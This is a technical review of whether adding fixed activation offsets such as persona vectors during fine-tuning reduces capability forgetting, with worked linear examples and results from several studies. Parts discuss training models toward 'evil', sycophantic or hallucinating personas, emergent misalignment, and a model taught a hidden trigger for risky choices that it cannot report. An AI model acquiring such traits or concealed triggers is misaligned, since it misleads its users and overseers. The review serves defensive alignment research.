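# Can adding fixed activation offsets during fine-tuning reduce capability forgetting?

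## What does it mean to forget during fine-tuning, and to intervene on activations?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further, usually on a fairly small set of examples chosen for one job. The model gets better at that job but often gets worse at other things it could do before. In preventative steering, the developer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state during fine-tuning and removes it before anyone uses the model. The method was designed to stop models from picking up unwanted character traits from flawed data. In one preliminary run, however, a model fine-tuned with an added "evil" vector kept its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while the same model fine-tuned without the vector lost a few points. This difference could be noise, since it comes from a single run. If the effect is real, preventative steering also protects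 abilities it was not designed to protect, with very little extra compute, and the reason is far from obvious.

### Weights, activations and steering vectors

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The layers' computations depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a given token at a given layer. Unlike weights, which persist from one text to the next, activations exist only while the model processes a particular text.

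In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer does not overwrite what came before it. It adds its output to a running vector, the residual stream. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, write this for a simplified network as

X_new = (W + I) X

where X is the layer's input, W its weight matrix and I the identity matrix, which leaves X as it is. The input passes through, and the layer's own contribution WX comes on top. For this reason a vector added at layer 20 is still in the sum when layer 21 and the layers after it read the stream.

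Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. The training program computes a loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens in the examples, and then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets the size of these steps. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes it as reliable on the target task but resource-intensive and prone to forgetting. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is the usual alternative that needs fewer resources. It freezes the original weights and trains a correction for each chosen weight matrix, made by multiplying two thin matrices. A 4,000 by 4,000 matrix has 16 million numbers, whereas a rank-64 correction needs only 512,000. The method is based on the assumption that the weight changes a new task requires are low-rank.

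Steering changes a model's activations directly and leaves its weights unchanged. It assumes that the model represents many high-level concepts, such as sentiment or truthfulness, as directions in activation space, so that pushing an activation along one of these directions makes the concept more prominent in the output. Researchers disagree about how far this holds. Ostermann and colleagues claim only that approximately linear structure is stable and widespread enough for interventions to work in practice. Inference-time steering adds or subtracts a vector along such a direction while the model generates text, and its effect ends when the intervention stops.

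### Building a persona vector and adding it

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait. The recipe that Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, follow begins with a set of questions likely to bring the trait out. A language model answers them under a prompt that tells it to be, say, evil, and a second model discards the answers that do not show the trait. The researchers collect "not evil" answers in the same way. They then run the model they want to steer over both sets, record its activations at each layer, average them over all the response tokens, and subtract:

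v = (mean activation on trait responses) − (mean activation on anti-trait responses)

This gives one vector per layer. Features the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, largely cancel. The vector contains the trait and anything else that differed between the sets, including accidental differences in tone or length. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) uses the same difference of means, but takes its vectors from a model fine-tuned into an unsafe persona and adds them to the residual stream of a separate, aligned model while it generates.

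Adding the vector to a layer takes one line:

h′ = h + c·v

Here h is the layer's normal output, c is a coefficient that sets the strength, and h′ is what the next layer receives. An activation offset is an addition like this made on every forward pass of training. Grant and colleagues apply it at every token position after layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model with 28 layers, usually with c = 2. They always train with LoRA, so their results apply to offsets combined with LoRA, not to offsets in full fine-tuning. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, try coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25, where c = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning.

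To suppress a trait at inference time, developers subtract its vector, but preventative steering adds the vector during training. A developer who does not want an evil model therefore trains it with the "evil" vector added, which surprises most people at first. The usual explanation is that the vector already supplies the trait, so the weights don't have to change to produce it. The developer removes the vector after training, but the weights keep any adjustments made in response to it.

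Such methods became attractive because of emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow flawed data. For example, a model trained only to write insecure code may start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that persona vectors cut misalignment outside the training domain by about 95%. A KL penalty, a loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original model's, did about as well but prevented meaningful learning on the harder tiers of one artificial task.

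Inoculation prompting has the same aim, but the developer adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait before the training examples and leaves it out after training. On moderately evil training data, Grant and colleagues measured an "evil" score of 34.3 out of 100 with no defence, 2.0 with inoculation prompts and 1.3 with preventative steering. Samyani compared the two methods in four fine-tuning settings and found that each had practical advantages.

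### Forgetting, drift and lost access

Capability forgetting is a drop, caused by fine-tuning, in performance on tasks the model could do before. When a model learns several tasks in sequence, researchers often average the drop across tasks. For each earlier task, *MSSR* (Lu, He et al., 2026) takes the model's score just after learning the task and subtracts its lowest later score, then averages the differences. For abilities that come from the original training, the natural baseline is the model's score before fine-tuning.

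If a model loses a hundred facts and gains a hundred others, its average accuracy does not change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore count individual questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it. They also subtract the number of such changes expected from guessing. On a test with four options where accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, their formula puts the changes from guessing at (0.2/3) × 0.3, or 2% of all questions. An unchanged MMLU score rules out a large net loss, but it does not show how many answers changed.

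Representation drift is distinct from forgetting. It is the change in a model's activations on the same input between the original and the fine-tuned model. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, measures it as the size of the change relative to the size of the original activations. In one arm of that study, a single LoRA adapter learned word inflection in seven languages, one after another. By the end, the activations on mathematics problems had changed by 97%, yet the loss on the reference solutions had gone down. *DLLM-JEPA* (2026), which tests an extra training objective for diffusion language models, also found that more drift did not mean more forgetting. The objective produced more drift than the baseline on a set of school mathematics problems, but forgetting of general text fell by 43–58% across the three tasks where the study measured it.

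The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by a fixed output matrix. Drift in that activation can overturn the right token's lead over a rival only through its component along the difference between the two tokens' rows in the matrix. A large drift may therefore be harmless, while a small one in a sensitive direction may be harmful. Drift is still informative when measured on a learned task's own inputs. In Wu's experiments, it closely tracked forgetting of that task (a rank correlation of 0.85), although these results all come from a single training seed.

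A fall in the score may also mean that the model still has an ability but can no longer use it, which Zheng and colleagues call spurious forgetting. They taught a small model facts about invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on new people. Accuracy on the old questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps. To find out whether the facts were gone, they briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and it still recovered to 96% when they retrained the model after the new task had ended.

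Results in a pretrained model are more mixed. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 on new facts. When the facts concerned invented people, recall of old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new ones, and then began a slow, lasting decline. When they concerned real products, recall never recovered by itself, but subtracting the largest single component of each weight update restored most of the old facts. Subtracting a random component of the same size had no effect.

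A model's outputs and its internal representations can also degrade at different times. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English and French, then continued with English alone. The model stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. Its internal representations of French degraded only after that point, and until then it could relearn the language immediately. In their main experiments, on an artificial grammar, the representations took orders of magnitude more training steps to degrade than the outputs did.

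If an offset saves a few points on MMLU, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the offset preserved knowledge that training would have erased or prevented a shift that would have hidden the knowledge for a while. Preventing such a shift would still be useful to anyone deploying the model, but a little retraining might achieve the same. Distinguishing the two cases requires a recovery test like the one Zheng and colleagues ran.

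Trained behaviours such as refusing harmful requests need their own measurement, since Tang and colleagues found large shifts in refusal across coefficients at which MMLU scores barely changed. *CapTrack* (2026) counts any harmful drift in default behaviour or reliability as forgetting, alongside loss of competence. Under that definition, a model that refuses less but knows just as much would count as having forgotten something, which would make the evidence on offsets and general ability hard to interpret. Refusal can also be lost in the recoverable sense. Zheng and colleagues reduced a chat model's safety score from 100% to 0% with ten training examples, then restored it to about 99% with ten others.

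### Why retention alone proves little

A model can avoid forgetting by learning nothing, as it would with a learning rate of zero. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) makes the same point about keeping a model at its starting weights, so it plots learning against forgetting for each method over a range of settings. A method is better when it learns more at the same level of forgetting, or forgets less at the same level of learning.

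How much the settings matter is clear from Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to choose the right calls to software tools, using nothing but ordinary training. Lowering the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step) cost 1.03 percentage points on the new task and saved 9.27 points on a suite of older abilities. They propose choosing settings by the sum of two changes in accuracy,

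(new-task accuracy after − before) + (old-task accuracy after − before)

or else fixing an acceptable amount of forgetting and taking the largest gain within it. The equal weights in the sum are a choice, and someone who cares more about old abilities could reasonably use others.

A comparison at one setting can therefore lead readers to credit a method for reducing forgetting when a smaller learning rate would also have reduced it. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) argues that this happened with LoRA, which had a reputation for learning less and forgetting less than full fine-tuning, because full fine-tuning also learns less and forgets less at a lower learning rate.

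An activation offset can evidently slow down learning that has nothing to do with its trait. Grant and colleagues trained a model on evil responses written entirely in capital letters, to see whether it would learn to write in capitals while resisting the evil behaviour. Without a defence, 99.4% of its output on held-out questions was in capitals. Adding the "evil" vector at c = 2 reduced this to 50.8%, and stronger vectors prevented the model from learning to write in capitals at all. A retained MMLU score is therefore evidence for an offset only if the steered model also learned its task about as well as an unsteered model with a well-chosen learning rate.

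### Two senses of "regularizer"

Whether an offset counts as a regularizer depends on which of two established definitions is used. *Regularization for Deep Learning*, a 2017 taxonomy, notes that the older literature reserved the word for a penalty term in the loss, but defines it much more broadly as any supplementary technique meant to make a model generalize better. Applied to forgetting, the strict definition covers a term or constraint that favours solutions near some reference, and the broad one covers anything in training that limits unwanted change.

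The plainest strict example adds a penalty on distance from the original weights:

total loss = task loss + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where θ stands for the current weights, θ₀ for the original ones, and λ for the strength of the pull. The choice of reference is decisive. In the artificial-grammar experiments of Luo and colleagues, a pull toward θ₀ could preserve the model's representations of rules missing from the new data. Weight decay, the same kind of pull but toward zero, made the model lose them sooner when it was strong enough. Both are regularizers in the strict sense, and only one of them protects what the model had.

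An activation offset adds no term to the loss, and its formula, h + c·v, does not include the original weights θ₀. It counts as a regularizer in the loose sense if it reduces forgetting while the model learns the new task equally well. To count in the strict sense, training with the vector in place would also have to favour weights that stay closer to the original model, or at least keep the model's behaviour on old tasks closer to what it was.

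## What happens to the weights when a fixed vector is added during training?

When a developer adds a fixed vector to a layer's output, the training loss depends on the sum of the vector and the activation that the weights produce. Training can adjust only the weights, so if the vector moves the sum too far in some direction, training lowers the loss by changing the weights to move the activation the other way. This correction stays in the model after the developer removes the vector. A small example with made-up numbers shows how large the correction is and when it leaves the model closer to where it started.

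### A linear example

The example is only an illustration and comes from no study. Suppose that a layer's activation has two coordinates, one for a skill that the developer wants and one for a trait that the developer does not want. Fine-tuning can add the same shift w to the activation on every input, and w starts at zero. The training examples fit best when the activation has moved by d = (4, 3), so the loss is

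L(w) = ‖w − d‖²

Ordinary training ends at w = d, where the model has gained 4 units of the skill and, as a side effect, 3 units of the trait. Its activations have drifted by √(4² + 3²) = 5 units.

With an offset v in place, the loss becomes

L(w) = ‖w + v − d‖²

which is lowest at w = d − v. The developer then removes v, so the deployed model's activations have shifted by d − v.

| Offset v during training | Deployed shift d − v | Drift |
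|---|---|---|
| none | (4, 3) | 5 |
| (0, 3) | (4, 0) | 4 |
| (4, 3) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 9) | (4, −6) | 7.2 |
| (0, 0, 3), on an unrelated third axis | (4, 3, −3) | 5.8 |

The offset (0, 3) gives the result a developer wants: the skill is intact and the trait is gone. With (4, 3), the model learns nothing, so it also forgets nothing. The offset (0, 9) has the right direction but is three times the right length, so the model ends up further from its starting point than it would after ordinary training. An offset on an unrelated axis leaves the trait at 3 and adds a new displacement.

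The drift falls when ‖d − v‖² is smaller than ‖d‖². Multiplying out the left side gives

‖d‖² − 2 d·v + ‖v‖² < ‖d‖²

and therefore

2 d·v > ‖v‖²

where d·v is the inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add). For (0, 3) the two sides are 18 and 9, so drift falls. For (0, 9) they are 54 and 81, so it rises. The offset (0, 6) lies exactly on the boundary: it turns +3 units of the trait into −3 and leaves the total drift at 5. If the vector is c·u, with u of length one, the condition becomes 0 < c < 2 d·u. An offset reduces drift only if its length is less than twice the distance that the data would have moved the model in that direction. A random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to d, so d·u is close to zero and nearly any random offset adds drift.

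If training instead uses a squared penalty of strength 1 on distance from the starting point, it minimizes ‖w − d‖² + ‖w‖² and ends at d/2 = (2, 1.5). This halves both the skill and the trait. The weights drift 2.5 from the starting point, compared with 4 under the well-chosen offset (0, 3), and the penalty can never push the model past its starting point, however strong it is. The offset does not reduce the skill, but the developer has to know the direction of the side effect and roughly its size.

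The formula d − v also does not depend on where training began. Suppose the model already has the trait and starts at (0, 3). Training with the offset (0, 3) still ends at (4, 0), so it removes the trait. Training with a penalty that pulls toward this new starting point would end at (2, 3) and preserve the trait. Grant and colleagues tested this case on a real model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly evil answers until it scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, then continued on the same data with the "evil" vector added. At c = 2 the final score was 61.0 points lower than without the vector. The endpoint of training depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on whether the model was evil to begin with. At every coefficient they tried on both this model and the original, the reductions differed by at most 2.8 points.

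When the data call for no shift, d is zero and the deployed shift is −v, so every offset adds drift. Chen and Arditi, in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, came close to this case by training a model on its own answers, which should leave its behaviour unchanged. They added vectors at all layers, whereas Grant and colleagues use a single layer. Scores for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination fell from above zero in the original model to about zero. Few developers would object to a less sycophantic model, but this change counts as drift because neither the data nor the original model called for it.

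This simplified example assumes that fine-tuning requires the same shift on every input, that the weights can produce exactly that shift, and that training can compensate for the vector in only one place. In a real model, the layers after the vector also train, and they can learn to process the displaced residual stream correctly without moving it back.

### The gradient along the "evil" direction

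Grant and colleagues looked for this compensation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their main training set has 4,681 conversations. The same model wrote the answers under prompts that asked for evil, and a filter kept the most evil ones. After three passes through this data without the vector, the model's average evil score from a judge model was about 92. With the vector added at c = 2, the score was 33.3, a large reduction but far from complete.

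The quantity they measured is the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation. With its sign reversed, it gives the direction in which moving the activation would lower the loss fastest:

gₜ = −∂L/∂hₜ

where hₜ is the activation at token t. They took the cosine between gₜ and the "evil" vector, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, and averaged it over tokens. A positive average means that the data push the activations toward evil.

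Before any training, the average cosine at layer 20 was 0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it, so the vector reversed the initial pull. Inoculation prompts lowered the cosine only to 0.0023. The same reversal can occur in the linear example, where the initial pull along the trait axis is 3 − c and c is the length of the offset. The pull changes sign when c exceeds 3, the size of the side effect the offset is meant to cancel.

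Adding a random vector of the same length also pushes the model in the opposite direction. But the data were not pushing the model along that random direction, so this push has nothing to reverse, and the data's push toward evil remains (last row of the table above).

These cosines describe what would happen if training could move activations directly, but training changes weights, and one weight update affects the activations at every token. Grant and colleagues therefore took a single training step on each of 100 sequences, once with the vector and once without, and compared the resulting activations with the vector absent in both cases. The step taken with the vector moved the activations less toward evil, or further away from it, in every sequence at layers 20 and 24 and in 88% of sequences at layer 16. The reversed gradient therefore carries over to the activations, at least for one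 step.

The change in the cosine over a full training run also fits the linear picture. With the vector present, the cosine moved toward zero, from −0.0226 to −0.0040 (on half as many sequences, so the starting value differs slightly), as it should when the weights approach a point where they and the vector together fit the data. When Grant and colleagues removed the vector and measured the same weights, the push toward evil had grown from 0.0122 to 0.0308. In the linear example, the pull that remains after the offset is removed is v itself. So a developer who later fine-tuned the protected model on similar data without the vector would start with a stronger push toward the trait than the original model had.

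### Forcing the gradient

Cosines of 0.01 or 0.02 are small, and a correlation between their sign and the outcome would not show that they affect it. Grant and colleagues tested for an effect by changing the gradient during training. They split each token's gradient at the output of all 28 layers into a component along the "evil" vector and the rest. They then forced the component to point away from evil, forced it to point toward evil, or deleted it. The table gives evil scores after one pass through the data, which is why the scores with no forcing differ from those above.

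| Defence during training | No change to gradient | Forced away from evil | Forced toward evil | Component deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| "Evil" vector, c = 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Inoculation prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient component away from evil almost entirely prevented the trait without any vector, though it modestly reduced the coherence score, from 89.4 to 81.8. Forcing it toward evil overrode both defences. It also made a model trained on harmless data evil, with an evil score of 97.7, although the model's coherence dropped to 47.5. The same manipulations along a random direction left the undefended model's evil score between 90 and 92. The sign of the gradient along this one direction can therefore determine whether the model becomes evil.

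As the last column shows, deleting the component had no effect on the undefended model, which became just as evil through other directions. With the vector in place, deleting it raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2. If the reversed push along the "evil" direction were the whole mechanism, the score should have returned to about 90. Instead, roughly 70% of the vector's protection remained (46 of 66 points), so the reversal accounts for only part of the defence, and most of it in this experiment works through something else.

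It isn't known what the rest is, but Grant and colleagues found a clue in how the vector changes the gradient. For 200 sequences, they subtracted the gradient without the vector from the gradient with it, then looked for the directions that accounted for most of the difference. A single direction accounted for 65.2% of the difference's squared size, so the vector changes the gradient in much the same way on most inputs. But the cosine between this direction and the "evil" vector was only 0.254. They calculated that at most about 8% of the total change lies along the "evil" vector.

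In the linear example that figure would be 100%, because shifting the activation along one axis doesn't change the gradient along the others. A real model's later layers are nonlinear, so shifting their input changes how they respond to everything else in it, and the gradient changes in directions that have no obvious connection to the trait. Any effect of an offset on unrelated abilities could come from these changes, but we can't tell from the linear example whether they help or harm.

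### Why the loss can rise while the defence improves

At small coefficients, a good offset makes the training examples easier to predict, as one might expect, since adding an "evil" vector should make evil answers more likely. But at the coefficients that protect best, the vector often makes the examples harder to predict.

The reason follows from how the loss depends on c. Raising c moves the activation at every token along v, so by the chain rule

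dL/dc = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)·v

The right side is the gradient along the vector, summed over tokens. While the data still push the weights toward the trait, this sum is negative, so adding a little more of the vector lowers the loss. When the loss is lowest, the sum is zero and the data no longer push the weights along the vector. Beyond that point the sum is positive, so adding more of the vector raises the loss and the data push the weights away from the trait.

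In the linear example, the loss before training with an offset of length c along the trait axis is 16 + (3 − c)². It falls from 25 at c = 0 to 16 at c = 3, then rises to 52 at c = 9. The trait score of the deployed model is 3 − c, so it falls throughout this range. At c = 9, the offset has overshot, which makes the loss high and the trait score low. Training can still reduce the loss by moving the weights further in the opposite direction.

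Grant and colleagues compared the two sides of the equation on 44 curves with different vectors, data and prompts. The measured slope of the loss matched the summed gradient almost perfectly. For the "evil" vector on evil data, the average cosine crosses zero at about c = 0.56, and the vector protects very little near that point. At c = 0.5 it lowered the already evil model's score by 8.9 points, compared with 61.0 at c = 2 and 88.4 at c = 9.

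The two trends also appear in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at c = 6 raised the initial loss by 3.7, making the typical correct token about 40 times less probable, and the evil score after training fell from 90.9 to 55.8. At c = 9, the loss rose by 7.3 and the score fell to 23.1. In Qwen3-4B, c = 2 lowered the initial loss slightly and the score after training was 42.2, while c = 9 raised the loss by 3.3 and the score was 12.7. A developer who chose the coefficient with the lowest initial loss would therefore get either the weakest useful protection or none.

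### Where the activations end up

If the push along the "evil" direction starts out reversed, the weights should move away from evil until they have compensated for the vector. The deployed model should then have a lower value along this direction than the original model, not just a similar one. Grant and colleagues checked this by projecting layer-20 activations onto the "evil" direction with the vector and the inoculation prompts removed. Only differences between models are meaningful on this scale, so the values below are relative to the original model.

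| Training | Change along the "evil" direction |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | +2.2 |
| "Evil" vector, c = 2 | −7.0 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the activations toward evil, and inoculation prompting reduced this movement by more than half. Training with the vector moved them away from evil instead, and they ended 7.0 from their starting point, further than ordinary fine-tuning had moved them. Most of this shift lasted beyond early training, since the projection varied by only 0.6 over the second half of the run.

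The offset increased representation drift along the axis where it acts most directly, which is awkward for a method that might protect a model against unwanted change. It fails the condition 2 d·v > ‖v‖² when the condition is applied to this axis alone, and it suppresses the trait partly because it fails. In these runs, inoculation prompting gave nearly the same evil score (31.6 after three passes) with less than a third of the displacement.

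The linear example overstates the effect. If c = 0.56 cancels the push exactly, then c = 2 should move the model about 2.6 times as far below its starting point as ordinary training moves it above, to roughly −15. The average cosine tends to reach zero a little before the loss reaches its minimum. Correcting for a typical gap brings the prediction to about −10, but the measured value was −7.0. Perhaps the later layers adapted to part of the vector, so layer 20 did not have to cancel all of it.

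The overshoot can be measured for optimism but not for evil, where the original model already has the lowest possible score, 0.0. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.7 for optimism before training and 88.7 after ordinary fine-tuning on optimistic answers. It scored 78.5 after fine-tuning with inoculation prompts and 67.5 with an "optimistic" vector at c = 2, so the prompts would have been the better choice for a developer who wanted the original personality back.

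Training can shift the weights very far to compensate for a large vector. With coefficients of 100, 500 and 1,000, the projection moved to between −556 and −982, compared with about −23 for the original model, and the models wrote nothing coherent. Forcing the gradient away from evil for three full passes had the same result. At ordinary strengths the displacement settles and the model keeps working, but only the developer's choice of c limits the displacement.

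These results do not show whether an offset increases or decreases total drift. Grant and colleagues' other measurements cover a single training step or the composition of the gradient, not the total distance between the original and final activations. Along the "evil" direction, the squared displacement rose from about 32 after ordinary training to 49 with the vector. Total drift could still have fallen if the vector reduced squared displacement in other directions by more than about 17. The large changes in the gradient outside the "evil" direction make this possible, but nobody has shown it. Testing it would take little compute. One would run both models on the same texts, including texts unrelated to the trait, and compare the full activation vectors.

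### Random vectors and "explaining away"

The usual explanation of preventative steering, that the vector supplies the trait and so the weights need not learn it, goes by the name "explaining away". Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give it a formal version for training that maximizes a reward while a KL penalty holds the model near its original outputs. The best possible model under such training is

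π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving response y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Now suppose that the reward favours a trait by accident, so that

r = r_target + λA

Here r_target is the reward the developer intended, and λ is the size of the accidental part. A is the log probability of the response under the steered model minus its log probability under the original model, so it is large for responses that the vector makes more likely. Subtracting λA leaves r_target, so training no longer rewards the trait. On this account, adding the vector during training subtracts λA. Bhalla and colleagues derive inoculation prompting in the same way, with a prompt in place of the vector.

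The account predicts that a vector must be related to the trait to work, and the controls support this. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on answers in pirate dialect. The pirate score was 95.2 without a defence, 89.2 with a random vector and 2.5 with a "pirate" vector of the same length. A vector for the wrong trait did little better than a random one. In an earlier version of their study, training on evil data produced a score of 90.8 with no defence, 42.6 with the "evil" vector and 81.2 with a "sycophantic" vector, even at high strength. However, a strong "evil" vector did protect against sycophancy, with a score of 57.8 compared with 50.0 for the "sycophantic" vector. The linear example allows for this asymmetry, because protection depends on how much a vector overlaps with the shift needed to fit the training data, and that shift differs between the two data sets.

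These controls are mainly evidence against another explanation, that the model learns the trait in full but ties it to the vector as a cue, and then seems harmless only because the cue is gone. Riché and Rolf (2026), in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, argue that this explains part of the reported benefit of inoculation prompting in at least some cases. If any cue would do, a random vector should work as well as an "evil" one, but it does not. Cues still play some part. Grant and colleagues evaluated the model trained with the "evil" vector under a different system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) from the one used in training. Its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. Much of the evil behavior that the model learned despite the vector was apparently tied to the training prompt,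 so a test under one prompt can misjudge how much of the trait the weights have kept.

The random-vector result is consistent with both explaining away and the overcompensation in the linear example, since both require a vector that overlaps with what the data teach. Other results do separate the two. Explaining away accounts for a push that shrinks to zero. Its derivation removes exactly the λA that it assumed was there, which corresponds to the offset (0, 3), and does not cover a vector that is several times too long. Yet the protection was weak near the neutral point and strong well beyond it. Explaining away also doesn't explain why a vector would remove a trait the model already has, or carry the activations past their starting point. Bhalla and colleagues do allow for overshoot in practice. When they measure how far their methods undo unwanted formatting habits, 100% means a return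 to the level before preference training, and anything higher counts as over-correction.

The rising loss is a harder problem for the account. If the vector makes the training answers less probable, then A is negative on average, and the vector explains nothing in the formula's sense. This is less of a problem for Bhalla and colleagues, because they train on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, where only the difference between the two values of A matters. A strong vector could make both responses less probable and still favour the one with the trait. That reasoning doesn't apply to Grant and colleagues' results, because they train on single answers. The "pirate" vector is also hard to reconcile with the everyday version of the explanation. At the strength that brought the score down to 2.5, adding it to the untrained model produced no pirate speech (a score of 0.1), so it can hardly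 have supplied the trait in any ordinary sense.

Explaining away fits inoculation prompting better. The prompts lower the loss on evil data, bring the push toward evil close to zero without clearly reversing it, and lower the score of an already strongly evil model by at most 1.6 points. But the explanation is incomplete, because removing the push along the "evil" direction had no effect by itself, while the prompts nearly eliminated the trait. The prompts also differ from a fixed vector in how they affect the gradients. Grant and colleagues averaged the change that the prompts cause in each layer's activations and added those averages as vectors during training. This protected the model, but at every layer, the gradients from undefended training were more similar to those under the prompts than the gradients from training with the vectors were.

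Overcompensation also has exceptions. On data that teach the model to hallucinate, the matching vector reverses the gradient at about c = 1.1, but even at c = 9 the hallucination score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Data that teach sycophancy showed no initial push along the "sycophantic" vector, if anything a slight one away from it, yet adding the vector reduced the score from 94.2 to 37.1. Grant and colleagues conclude that a reversed gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection. They still recommend measuring the gradient before training, because this takes one pass over a few hundred examples and the gradient's sign agreed with the outcome for evil in all four models they tried.

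## How much of what fine-tuning changes is a constant shift?

The linear example assumed that fine-tuning needs the same shift on every input. A real weight change shifts activations differently on each input, and a fixed vector can replace it only if those shifts are nearly the same. They often are when a model learns a style or a persona, and even on many question-answering tasks. But the right vector can be hard to find, and a shift that is uniform across one training set may be different on other text.

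### A steering vector as a change of bias

Most steps inside a transformer layer compute Wz + b, where z is the incoming activation, W a weight matrix and b a bias, a vector that is the same for every input. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put weight updates and steering into one formula:

h = (W + ΔW)z + (b + Δb)

Steering with c·v changes a layer's bias b by Δb = c·v and leaves its weights W unchanged. Preventative steering therefore gives the layer an extra output bias only during training. LoRA usually keeps b fixed and adds ΔWz, which depends on the input.

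The smallest LoRA update has rank one. It is the product of a column u and a row aᵀ, so it adds

ΔWz = (a·z)u

which Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, describe as a steering vector with an input-dependent weight. If a·z stays between 1.9 and 2.1 on all inputs, the adapter is practically the fixed vector 2u. If a·z is 2 on legal questions and 0 on everything else, the adapter works as a switch, and no fixed vector can do the same.

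An update of higher rank is a sum of such terms. With μ for the average of z over some set of inputs,

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The first term is constant and the second averages to zero, so LoRA can produce a nearly constant shift without a trainable bias if the inputs have a large average. It can cancel an offset v in the same way. The update −vμᵀ/‖μ‖² adds −v multiplied by (μ·z)/‖μ‖², a factor that equals 1 when z = μ but varies with the input. Once the developer removes the offset, the leftover shift will therefore be larger on some inputs than on others.

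Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use similar reasoning to convert LoRA adapters into vectors. They multiply the update by a strength s, calculate how fast each activation changes as s rises from zero, and average that rate over a data set. Their bound on the error has two parts. The first grows with s² because the effects of a large update aren't proportional to its size, though some other vector might still fit them well. The second grows with how much the rate varies between inputs, and choosing a better vector can't remove it.

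### Adapters that add nearly the same vector everywhere

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked at what trained adapters add in practice. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on tasks where the model has to infer something no example states. In one task, the examples give distances from "City 12345" to real cities, and the test asks which city City 12345 is. In another, a codename stands for a function such as 3x + 2. In a third, the model is trained to always pick the risky option, or always the safe one, and then has to describe its own attitude to risk. An adapter on one well-chosen layer did at least as well on these tests as adapters on every layer.

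They recorded the vectors that this adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet. Nearly all pairs among these 40 vectors had a cosine close to 1 in absolute value, so the adapter was adding something along a single line, whatever the text. However, this measure doesn't capture sign or length, so a rank-one adapter would give the same result even if the sign and size of the vector it added varied a great deal.

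A stricter test is to replace the adapter with one fixed vector. For the vector's direction, Wang and colleagues used either the first principal component of the adapter's outputs over 20 tokens or the average of the outputs after scaling each to length one. They set its length to the average projection of the outputs onto that direction. On the function task, these vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and they transferred less well to questions about the function.

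Vectors the researchers trained from scratch matched or beat the adapters on all three tasks. But on the city and function tasks, they added the vector only at the codename's tokens, whereas preventative steering adds its vector at every token. A fact about one name seems to need a vector that is added only where the name appears. In a run that teaches a thousand such facts, no single vector could plausibly replace everything the model learns.

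In a fourth task, the model had to choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a fixed vector at the final token of every prompt, with or without the trigger, was enough to get nearly all held-out examples right. This probably works through attention, the step that brings information from earlier tokens into each token. The vector changes the final token's attention query, which determines what information is brought in, so that it matches only if the trigger is present. When the researchers restored the original model's queries at that token in every layer, the trigger stopped working. A constant change to an activation can therefore have a conditional effect on behaviour. Neither the vector nor the adapter made the model able to report that it had a trigger.

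### Constant and varying parts across many tasks

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, give the broadest measurements. They trained LoRA adapters for 18 language models on 26 benchmarks and split the resulting change in activations into its average over inputs and the remainder. The average accounted for 83% of the squared size of the change on 17 tasks in reasoning, knowledge and classification, and for 71% on nine behaviours such as answering in a given language. It accounted for 81% when they used full fine-tuning on the 17 tasks.

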